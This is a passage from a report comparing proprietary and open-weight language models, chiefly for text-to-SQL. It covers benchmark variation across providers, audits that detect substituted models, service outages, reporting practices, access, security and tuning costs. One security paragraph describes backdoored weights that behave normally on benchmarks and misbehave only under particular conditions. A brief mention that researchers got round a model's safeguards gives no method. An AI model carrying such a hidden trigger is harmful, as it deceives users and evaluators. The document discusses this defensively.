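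The spacing fault lowered the score by more than the 2.5 points that separated GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 when Pramanik and colleagues ran both in the same pipeline. A tester who used a faulty provider for the open-weight model and did not look at the failed queries could have measured a gap twice as large.

The first version of the study contained a larger mistake. It reported that an 8-bit copy of the same model, reached through an API, scored about 13 points lower than the self-hosted copy, and attributed the gap to quantisation. But 508 of the hosted copy's 1,534 answers had hit the 1,024-token limit while the model was still explaining its reasoning, so they were cut off before the query and would have been wrong at any precision. The self-hosted copy had never needed more than 437 tokens, and it is unclear why the hosted copy wrote so much more. Beskorovainyi withdrew the claim and raised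 the limit to 4,096 tokens for the new runs, which produced no cut-off answers. Beskorovainyi's company sells software built on open-weight models for closed networks, so the withdrawn claim would have helped its business.

The study also shows how much results can vary when the same test is repeated. One of the tested methods resends the original prompt and repairs only the queries that fail to run, so the remaining questions are in effect tested twice. For Llama-3.3-70B, served at 8-bit precision through an API, 27 of these questions went from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. These changes made up 3.7% of all verdicts but nearly cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about 0.1 points.

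Changes in individual answers between runs do not always cancel out. Between two sessions of the self-hosted Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 34 questions went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, raising its score by 1.9 points. Beskorovainyi could not find the cause in the logs. The study advises readers to ignore differences of less than about one point, but this example suggests that margin is sometimes too small.

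### gpt-oss-120b from many providers

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest of 30 questions, running it 32 times at each provider. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores in the first chart and in an update on 20 August:

| Provider | First results (%) | 20 August (%) |
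|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks, DeepInfra and three others | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |

One question is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail's result is one question below the best and Azure's is four below. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium. Customers who asked for high effort would have seen no sign of this except worse answers. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models and promised in a press release that they keep the original accuracy.

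Azure's parameters were fine, and the score recovered as soon as Microsoft updated the software. Amazon's gap lasted longer and extended beyond mathematics. According to the blogger Durner, Amazon's copy also trailed the best provider by 6.3 points on a set of science questions and by 4.9 on an instruction-following test.

A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a regular index. The company runs each open-weight model on its own servers, following the developer's instructions, to get reference results. It then sends every provider the same three tests, which cover tool calling, hard academic questions and long documents. Each provider's score is its result as a percentage of the reference result, averaged over the three tests.

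To decide whether a difference is real, Artificial Analysis repeats every test between three and 25 times and measures how much the scores vary. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes a 95% interval that allows for variation in both the provider's runs and the reference runs. An endpoint (one provider's service for one model) counts as different only if the whole interval is above or below 100%.

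The causes that Artificial Analysis reports are mostly settings and software:

- On GLM-5.2, some providers capped the length of replies so tightly that the model ran out of room while reasoning. The most restrictive ones scored half the reference result or less on the academic questions.
- On gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, because providers parse and format tool calls differently.
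- Some endpoints also wrote far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting.
- On DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

The average can hide a fault that matters for a particular job. An endpoint that scored 22% instead of 37% on tool calling but matched the reference on the other two tests would still have an index of 86%. A company building a SQL agent, which depends on tool calls, should look at the separate results, although none of the three tests involves SQL.

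Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b in *Token Arena* and found scores from 80.5% to 86.2% on HumanEval+, a test of writing short Python functions. They attribute the lower scores to providers that run the model in 8 bits instead of 16. That explanation is doubtful, because OpenAI published most of the model's parameters in a 4-bit format, so an 8-bit copy need not lose anything. The spread may be real, but it could equally come from the effort and length settings.

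### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, tests other companies' copies of them against its own service. It introduced the K2 Vendor Verifier in 2025 after seeing large differences in tool calling. The test sends 4,000 requests to a provider and records how each reply ended, how many tool calls it contained and how many of them were valid. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI* reports that in one round, Moonshot's faster Turbo service was 99.26% similar to its standard one, compared with 92.87% for NovitaAI's copy, 70.49% for Nebius's and 48.93% for AtlasCloud's.

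For the later Kimi K2 Thinking, the main measure is how often the provider's copy decides to call a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. EvalScope's *K2 verifier* describes it as an F1 score, which combines two shares:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of the provider's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also made one, and *R* is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the provider's copy also made. Calling tools too often lowers *P*, and calling them too rarely lowers *R*. The measure shows agreement with Moonshot's service, so a copy that made better decisions could in principle score lower. Moonshot also competes with the providers it tests.

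An engineer's account on the vLLM website shows what can lie behind a low result. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the first run of Kimi K2 on vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls from the verifier's requests, while Moonshot's own service produced 1,286. Three faults lay between the parameters and the result:

1. vLLM passed the chat template only the options that the template openly declared, and Kimi's template had not declared the one that adds the marker opening the model's turn. Without that marker, the model carried on writing the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
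2. When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. Kimi labels each tool call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. If the conversation held identifiers in another style, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote `search:2`. The parser then failed and threw away a call that was otherwise sound.

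Moonshot updated the template, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the account gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed, and the engineer found that the model was calling tools not offered in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that limits the model, token by token, to the tools in the request. The official service therefore performed better partly because of software that Moonshot had not released with the parameters.

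In 2026, alongside Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for K2 Thinking to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The first test, which a provider must pass before the others begin, checks that the provider enforces such limits. The rest cover reading text in images, visual questions, tool calling, long mathematical answers and agentic programming. The long answers are meant to expose quantisation damage and memory faults that short tests miss. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is too long to run before every purchase.

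### Audits of what an endpoint serves

The tests described so far assume that the provider is running the right model. Researchers have also checked that assumption using only the provider's replies.

An early method, Model Equality Testing, collects many replies from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, a result that *One Token Is Enough* (2026) and *AgentProv* (2026) both cite as motivation. A flag shows that something differs, but the cause may be as harmless as an added system prompt. Parikh reports that in *AgentProv*'s experiments, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected genuine copies 67% of the time when the provider had added a prompt. In the same study, 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints departed from the official chat template. The share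 of Llama endpoints running altered parameters may therefore be well below a third.

*AgentProv* avoids the problem by looking at which tools a model chooses to use, since an added prompt affects those choices less than it affects the wording. Parikh instead asked models 96 questions such as "Name a smell", to be answered in one word. Most models agree on most questions, but each has habits of its own. The method scores a batch of answers under each of 94 known models by adding up

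$$\log \frac{k + 0.1}{K + 0.1\,D}$$

over the answers. Here *k* is how often the model gave the same answer to the same question in earlier sampling, *K* is how many answers it gave to that question in all, and *D* is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave. The highest total wins. If one model had said "petrichor" in six of its eight answers and another never had, a single "petrichor" would be 6.1/0.1 = 61 times as likely under the first. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

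In October 2026 Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they advertised. The other four had different explanations:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | The provider was running Gemma 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The provider had turned reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved; this was Mistral's own service |
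| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved; the match changed between runs |

There is strong evidence that the first endpoint, offered as Llama 4 Maverick, was serving Gemma 4. Two of its three replies identified the model as Gemma 4. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three messages, which exactly matches Gemma 4's counts, while Llama 4 Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

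Outright substitution therefore looks rare on this marketplace, but a match does not guarantee the same accuracy. Of the 92 matching endpoints, 18 still answered differently from other providers of the same model. One reason was that some endpoints used reasoning more often than others. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% of requests at one, and on none at the other three.

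Two other methods look for subtler changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks for random choices and looks for replies that the advertised model would rarely give. If a provider sends a share ε of requests to a cheaper copy, and each of those reveals the copy with probability *q*, the chance of seeing nothing in *m* requests is roughly e^(−εqm). Keeping that chance below δ takes

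$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

requests. With a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen3 model, *q* was 0.42 on the best kind of question. Catching a provider that used the copy for one request in ten would then take about 72 requests at δ = 0.05. On a poorly chosen question, *q* was only 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate, so the method depends on finding the right question for each model.

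*API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for differences among honest providers, then counts only the replies that remain unusual for the advertised model. In tests on 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

### Proprietary services

Customers cannot run a reference copy of a proprietary model, so they have to rely on its name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, refers to one fixed version. An undated name, such as gpt-4o-mini, refers to whichever version the owner currently offers under it, so a score may describe a version that is no longer offered under that name. Even a dated name fixes only the parameters, and the server, its software and any hidden prompt can still change.

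Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of such changes in September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three faults in its servers. Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI all offer the same Claude models, but the faults did not affect them equally:

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
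|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | Peak of 0.18% | Less than 0.0004% |
| Servers occasionally favoured tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in English text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | None | None |
| The program that picks the next token sometimes dropped the most likely one | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None | None |

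The last fault began because different parts of the system did the same calculation at different precisions, 16 and 32 bits, and could identify different tokens as the most likely. Engineers worked around the problem in December 2024, and when they removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a second bug. The faults therefore had the same kinds of causes as those at hosts of open-weight models.

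Benchmark runs during those weeks could have given different results on different clouds, or on the same cloud a day apart. Routing was also "sticky", meaning a customer whose first request reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so two testers running the same questions on the same afternoon could have seen quite different scores. Anthropic admits that its own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it does not usually publish this much detail about its infrastructure, so a lack of incident reports from a company is weak evidence that it has had no incidents.

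In April 2026 Anthropic explained what had caused another month of complaints, this time about its programming assistant Claude Code. The API was unaffected. On 4 March the company had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times. From 26 March, according to LeadDev, a bug made the program repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning within a session. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) adds that a line in the system prompt had lowered the score on a coding evaluation by 3%. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April. A score measured through Claude Code in that period reflects the program as much as the model. The same caution applies to AIMultiple's test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and most of the other models did not.

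Hidden context is another source of variation. Parikh asked models for the date through OpenRouter without a system prompt. The bill for Grok 4.7 showed 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o on the same question, and 1,152 of the 1,247 came from a stored prefix that was the same every time. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date, which must have come from outside its parameters, but its bill showed no extra tokens. Either OpenRouter or the models' owners could have added this material, which the caller cannot see.

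Some customers buy proprietary models through resellers, also called relays. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tested relays with obscure factual questions that a model answers the same way each time, even when it is wrong. Other models seldom make the same mistakes, so frequent disagreement with the official service suggests that a relay is using a different model. The test flagged 7 of 28 relay endpoints for answers inconsistent with the official service, mostly endpoints advertising expensive proprietary models. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as grounds for further investigation.

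Fallback can also mix models within one test. Developers can set a router or application to send a request to another model or provider when the first choice is overloaded or returns an error. If 5% of the questions went to a model that is 20 points weaker, the score would fall by one point. Parikh turned fallback off and fixed the provider for each request. Without these settings, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick on the audit day had the same billed token counts as the endpoint running Gemma 4.

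### Prompts and harnesses built for another model

A tester can also lower a model's score by using prompts and tools that suit a different model. The effect seems small on simple question-answering. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of gpt-oss on 198 difficult science questions with several prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but that spread could be chance because there were so few questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

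Harnesses matter much more when a model works through many steps. Zhang and colleagues' olympiad results are the clearest example. Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 162 points in Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models, but tied with it in the researchers' own harness, HOA. A tester with only Codex would have reported a large lead for the proprietary model. The two harnesses differ in more than their prompts, so these results do not show which feature of Codex held Kimi K3 back. A full comparison would also include a harness that Moonshot built for Kimi.

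Kimi K2's problems on vLLM suggest some reasons why scores may differ between providers. If a harness numbers tool calls in its own style, Kimi can copy that style and write calls that the parser rejects. Moonshot's service renames the old identifiers before they reach the model, but other providers may not.

Reasoning history is another example. Moonshot's service checks that a harness passes the model's earlier thinking back to it, and Artificial Analysis does the same for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when a task takes several turns. A harness written for a model that does not need this may discard the reasoning, as the Claude Code bug did with Claude's.

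Settings that look neutral can also favour one side. A tester might set the temperature to 0 for every model to make the runs comparable, although Moonshot recommends 1.0 for K2 Thinking. Giving every model the same reply limit disadvantages those that reason at length.

Tuned models can also score lower when the harness changes. ReViSQL was trained to write out what each of the supplied notes requires, so a general-purpose prompt that omits the notes or the instruction to do so would test it on a task it was not trained for. For a fair comparison, a tester should choose a prompt for each model and also run both models in both harnesses, reporting all four scores if the models' ranking changes with the harness.

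### What a report should state

Reusing a score requires enough detail to repeat the test or to recognise that conditions have changed:

| Detail | Open-weight model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Where the parameters came from and which revision | The full dated name, or the undated name and a warning |
| Host | The provider, with fallback off, or the tester's own hardware and serving software | The owner's service or the particular cloud, and the model name returned with each reply |
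| Precision | As published, or how it was changed | Usually unknown |
| Input | Chat template, system prompt and full test prompt | System prompt, full test prompt and the name and version of the harness |
| Generation settings | Temperature, top-p and reasoning effort | The same, including any defaults left unchanged |
| Length | Input and output limits, and how many replies reached them | The same |
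| Reading the reply | Tool-call parser and the code that extracts the SQL | The code that extracts the SQL |
| Timing | Dates of the test and the number of repeated runs | The same |

Artificial Analysis publishes most of the details in the first column for its reference runs. Its entry for GLM-5.3 lists eight Nvidia B200 processors, version 0.5.18 of the serving program SGLang, 8-bit parameters, an input limit of 262,144 tokens and both parsers. The entry for Meta's Muse Spark Open also records a correction to the tool-call parser that the company had to install. Jia asks testers to fix the precision and the reasoning mode and to disclose the parser and sampling settings, after finding that these settings could change a result.

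Saving the raw replies is as useful as recording the settings. Beskorovainyi had saved every answer, so 20 earlier runs could be rescored without calling the models again, and anyone can now check the corrected figures. Even a fully documented score can become outdated, because providers update their software without notice. Artificial Analysis therefore dates every result and retests the endpoints from time to time.

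## Whether a proprietary model is the safer default

A proprietary model can be safer in some ways and riskier in others. Many companies choose one before testing anything on their own data because it seems cautious, but they don't all mean the same thing by "safe". Some expect more correct answers, better handling of unexpected requests, or a service that behaves the same way next year. Others want continued access, private data, security or a predictable bill.

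### How common the assumption is

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of companies' spending on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report on enterprise AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Open-weight models accounted for 19% of usage but 4% of spending. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in finding that money goes to the leading laboratories.

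The two shares differ almost entirely because of price. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the report's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would make up

$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.13}{0.19 \times 0.13 + 0.81 \times 0.70} \approx 4.2\%$$

of the bill. The spending share therefore says little about how far companies trust open-weight models. Over the year, it fell from 6% to 4% while the usage share rose from 11% to 19%.

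Companies that route requests to many models report higher use of open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November on the gateway that the database company Databricks runs for its customers. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a 56% share for August on the gateway of Vercel, which serves software developers. Both companies benefit when customers mix models, and customers who use a gateway are probably more willing than most to try alternatives.

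Counting businesses instead of tokens gives a much lower figure. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI and manage their spending through the company Ramp paid in July for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. A few heavy users can change a token count substantially even if most companies do nothing differently. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found open-weight models "far from the norm" in August, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

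Opinion surveys are less reliable than any of these counts. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of responding companies could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports that most of the 259 executives who answered a question from the consultancy Capgemini expected to use more open-weight models, though some of them may have been similarly unsure which models are open-weight.

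Inertia probably explains some of the proprietary models' lead. Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that only 11% of teams had changed model provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing, according to BigDATAwire. A company that starts with a proprietary model will probably stay with its provider, whether or not it compares alternatives.

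### Accuracy on the task and on unforeseen tasks

The evidence is mixed on whether a proprietary model is the safer default for a company's own task. Tuned open-weight models beat proprietary ones on BIRD's corrected questions, which resemble the tuned models' training data, but mostly trailed them on larger databases and hospital records. Proprietary models also differ widely from one another, so a buyer who picks one without testing could end up with a much weaker one. In Sarı's November test, 34 points separated Claude Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Sol, far more than the gap between the tuned model and the best proprietary pipeline in any of the SQL comparisons.

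Proprietary models have a stronger case on work that nobody foresaw. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of task that they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Since the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the lag means that closed models can handle tasks

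$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no reason to exaggerate this gap. It also found that open models' task lengths were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up about 11 months after September 2026, but the similar forecast that Dborin distrusted, in which the lag vanished around 3 December, has already failed.

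A person can write a single SQL query in minutes, and closed models lead only on much longer tasks. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model, and companies can reserve premium models for their hardest problems. But an analyst who asks for a query today may ask next month for an agent that finds out why revenue fell, a longer task that could take dozens of queries and some reading of documents.

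A tuned SQL model would probably do badly at that, so its owner also needs a general model, which could be proprietary or open-weight. The owner can then send SQL questions to the tuned model and everything else to the general one. Fitz Nowlan, an executive at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that his company was investigating a similar arrangement, routing some prompts to open-weight models if the savings justified it. Routing adds a source of error, because some requests will go to the wrong model.

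### Stability

A proprietary service can change while keeping the same name, either through faults, as happened with Anthropic's servers and Claude Code, or because its owner changes it deliberately. When Claude Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July 2026 after a forced withdrawal, it had a new safety classifier, a small AI system that screens requests for signs of hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

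Coding scores for Fable 5 from 10 June and 2 July therefore measure two different services. Mozilla notes that the index scores it uses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks, so some published rankings already include such rerouting. Ordinary sales questions should seldom trigger a hacking filter, so rerouting probably has little effect on text-to-SQL. A buyer can check this by counting the rerouting notices in a test run.

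A downloaded model's parameters never change, and a company that also freezes the serving software and settings will get nearly the same behaviour for as long as it likes. Renting an open-weight model gives up much of this advantage, because hosts change their software too. Li and colleagues measured hosted open-weight services in late 2025 and found that customers kept using old versions after newer ones came out. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, still had substantial traffic. They suggest that companies are reluctant to replace a version that has passed their own tests. Their data cover a single quarter, so they could not test this explanation directly.

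### Continued access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most capable models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals, effective immediately, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips used to train AI models, but never to a model itself.

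The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce".

Most customers probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been available for three days, Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group of partners, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The episode matters more as a precedent, since a similar order against a model in use for a year would stop, without notice, any application that depended on it.

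New models may also arrive late. An executive order of 2 June set out a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models for up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) stresses that the order creates no compulsory licence, but also reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a smaller group. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress’s *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A delay harms a buyer much less than a withdrawal, because the current model keeps working.

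Ordinary model retirements affect many more customers than government orders do. The owners of proprietary models regularly switch off old versions, usually after announcing a date. Customers have to move their prompts to a successor and retest everything, even if the old version suited them better. Many companies keep running older models until the owner retires them. In November 2026 Databricks was still tracking Claude Opus 4.8 alongside Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and had separate categories for older Anthropic and OpenAI models.

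Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They therefore cannot switch off a copy that a company has downloaded, or fix a fault in it. The company has to provide the hardware, update the serving software and retrain the model when its database changes.

Companies that rent access to a hosted model do not have this protection. A host can drop an old model when demand falls, and by October 2026 OpenRouter had only one provider for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A customer that has kept a copy of the parameters can still run the model on its own servers.

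Governments can act against open-weight models too. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would leave the files on a company's servers, but might make it illegal to use them. This risk matters most for models from China. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), citing the Menlo Ventures survey, reports that 89% of American companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi models alone account for 61%.

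### Control of data

People cite data security as a reason to choose either kind of model. The chief information officers in Wang and colleagues' survey gave it as a reason to prefer proprietary models, and Fortune lists greater control over data among the attractions of open-weight ones. The concerns may differ, as one company may trust a large supplier's security staff more than its own, while another may fear that the supplier will train a competing product on its data.

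A text-to-SQL request discloses the schema, the notes and often some sample rows along with the question. A pipeline such as the one Pramanik and colleagues built also summarises the values in each column before anyone asks a question. For a hospital or a bank, the sample rows alone may contain legally protected details.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps its data in-house. Pramanik and colleagues recommend their method for sensitive data partly for this reason, though they note that open-weight models generally write less accurate SQL than the best proprietary ones. The gap in their own pipeline was 2.5 points, which a hospital might gladly accept. Renting the same open-weight model from a host sends the data to a third party, just as a proprietary service would. Data control therefore depends on who runs the model, and a company gains no control over its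 data by renting an open-weight model from a host it trusts less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

A company can also send less of its data, either by replacing sample rows with invented ones of the same form or by sending only the tables that a question needs. This may lower accuracy, because the model often relies on real values to choose the right column.

### Security

Anthropic has compared how well both kinds of model find security flaws, a skill that matters for code review. While the export controls were in force, it gave several models the task from the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was trying to show that the report revealed nothing special about Fable 5. The test also covered only a handful of flaws, and finding known flaws is easier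 than searching a large program for new ones.

The proprietary service has safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. Anthropic's classifiers screen each request, and US government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. These safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing the model, so they give little protection to a company whose own staff ask about sales figures. Anyone running an open-weight model can also put their own filter in front of it.

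For text-to-SQL, the larger danger is a query that does harm or shows people data they should not see. Execution accuracy does not measure this, so a query that returns the right rows passes on BIRD even if it also reads a salary table that the user is not allowed to see. Even a highly capable model can write such a query, because it may lack information about who is allowed to see which data. The usual protection is in the database, where the model's queries should run under a read-only account with the user's permissions and a time limit. These measures work equally well for open-weight and proprietary models.

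Tampered weights are a risk mainly for open-weight models. Someone could alter a copy so that it performs normally on benchmarks and misbehaves only in particular circumstances, and reading the model's billions of weights would not reveal this behaviour. The risk is greatest with copies and tuned versions uploaded by strangers. A checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, can confirm that a download is identical to the developer's original, but not that the original was sound.

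Customers of a proprietary model have no weights file to check, so they depend entirely on the owner's internal security. They face less risk from copies distributed by strangers, but a reseller may still give them a different model. Fang and colleagues suspected this of a quarter of the relay endpoints they tested. With either kind of model, limiting what the model can do protects a buyer better than trusting its origin.

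### Cost, including staff

Open-weight models cost less than a fifth as much per token as closed ones on average, but those prices come from hosts that keep their machines busy. Companies with their own hardware often fail to do so. In a September 2026 VentureBeat survey of companies running AI in production, 81% said the processors they use sit idle at least half the time.

Idle hardware can cancel the saving from using an open-weight model. ReViSQL-K2.6 costs 3.5 cents a question at hosted prices, compared with 5.6 cents for the best proprietary pipeline in the same test. If a company's own servers matched the hosted price only when fully busy, running them half the time would raise the cost to 7 cents a question. They would have to be busy about 63% of the time to match the proprietary pipeline's cost.

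Tuning adds labour costs. Few companies have the staff to do it, and 观察者网 reports that 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. Of those who did, 91% relied on outside partners. The largest of these costs may be paying experts to check the training examples. At $80 an hour, the 1,250 to 2,500 hours estimated earlier for a training set like ReViSQL's would cost $100,000 to $200,000.

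Whether this pays depends on how many questions the company asks and on what a wrong answer costs it. Let *F* be the one-off cost of tuning, *c*ₚ and *c*ₜ the cost per question of the proprietary and tuned models, *a*ₚ and *a*ₜ their accuracy, and *w* the cost of a wrong answer. The number of questions needed to recover the outlay is

$$N = \frac{F}{(c_p - c_t) + (a_t - a_p)\,w}.$$

Take *F* as $150,000 and suppose that the company achieves the same advantage as ReViSQL-K2.6, which was 2.1 cents and 8.4 points:

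| Cost of a wrong answer | Questions needed | Time at 1,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 million | About 20 years |
| $1 | 1.4 million | About 4 years |
| $5 | 340,000 | About 11 months |
| $20 | 88,000 | About 3 months |

Savings on tokens alone would almost never cover the cost of the experts. The case for tuning depends on how much an error costs, and $5 is only a few minutes of an analyst's time. The calculation leaves out hosting staff and retraining, both of which lengthen the payback period. A company that can reuse BIRD-Platinum or generate its examples automatically would recover its money sooner.

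### How long a tuned model keeps its lead

New general models come out every few months, while a tuned model stays the same. If the general models catch up before the tuned model has paid for itself, the tuning loses money. Scores on BIRD's hidden test give a rough idea of how fast general models improve. GPT-4 scored 54.9% in July 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 72.8% in June 2026, an average gain of half a point a month. At that rate, a six-point lead would last about a year.

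Snowflake's Arctic fits this estimate, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had caught up with its 2025 score by June 2026. ReViSQL-K2.6 led by roughly six points in August 2026, but that lead may have shrunk since.

Progress on SQL has been less steady than the average suggests. When Pramanik and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-5.2 in their pipeline, its score rose by only 0.8 points. Errors in BIRD's gold queries may hide part of the improvement by lowering the strongest models' scores.

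Pramanik and colleagues see this as a reason to avoid tuning, because a system built on prompts improves automatically when a better base model comes out, while fine-tuning has to start again. The training run does have to be repeated, but the checked examples can be reused for the next open-weight model, as BIRD-Platinum's were for both Qwen3-235B and the newer Kimi-K2.6. The computing for another run usually costs little compared with the experts' time.

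Open-weight base models are improving too. Mozilla writes that the gap to the closed leader "resets every release cycle", so a company that retrains on the best current base about every six months keeps most of the benefit of general progress. A company that tunes a model only once will probably lose its lead in about a year.

After a rival overtakes it, the tuned model still answers as many questions correctly as on the day it went into use, as long as the database stays the same. Changes to the database can do more damage than a rival's new release. For example, a column added after training will not have been in the model's training data.

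### A test a buyer can run

A company can answer most of the accuracy and cost questions with a few hundred of its own questions. The work takes a few weeks, mostly spent on checking the reference answers:

1. **Sample real questions.** Draw at least 300 at random from the requests that staff have sent to analysts or typed into existing tools. Remove duplicates, and keep the rest out of any training set. Include some questions that the database cannot answer, since a good system should decline them.
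2. **Check the reference answers.** Have two people write a query for each question independently and settle their differences. Record every acceptable reading of an ambiguous question. Run the queries on a second copy of the database with altered rows, so that a wrong query is less likely to match by luck.
3. **Choose the candidates.** Include the proprietary model that the company would otherwise buy, the tuned open-weight model and the same open-weight model without tuning. The untuned model shows how much of any lead comes from the tuning.
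4. **Give each a fair chance.** Write a prompt for each candidate on separate practice questions. Give all of them the same notes on the company's terms, and let the general models reason at full effort.
5. **Fix the conditions.** Use dated model names, name the provider, turn off fallback and record the settings.
6. **Run every candidate on the same questions.** Repeat the run at least three times to see how much the scores vary, and save the raw replies.
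7. **Read the failures.** Look at every question on which the candidates disagree. A faulty reference answer or a missing space is easy to correct at this stage.
8. **Keep the set.** Run it again when a new model comes out, when a provider changes something, and at least twice a year.

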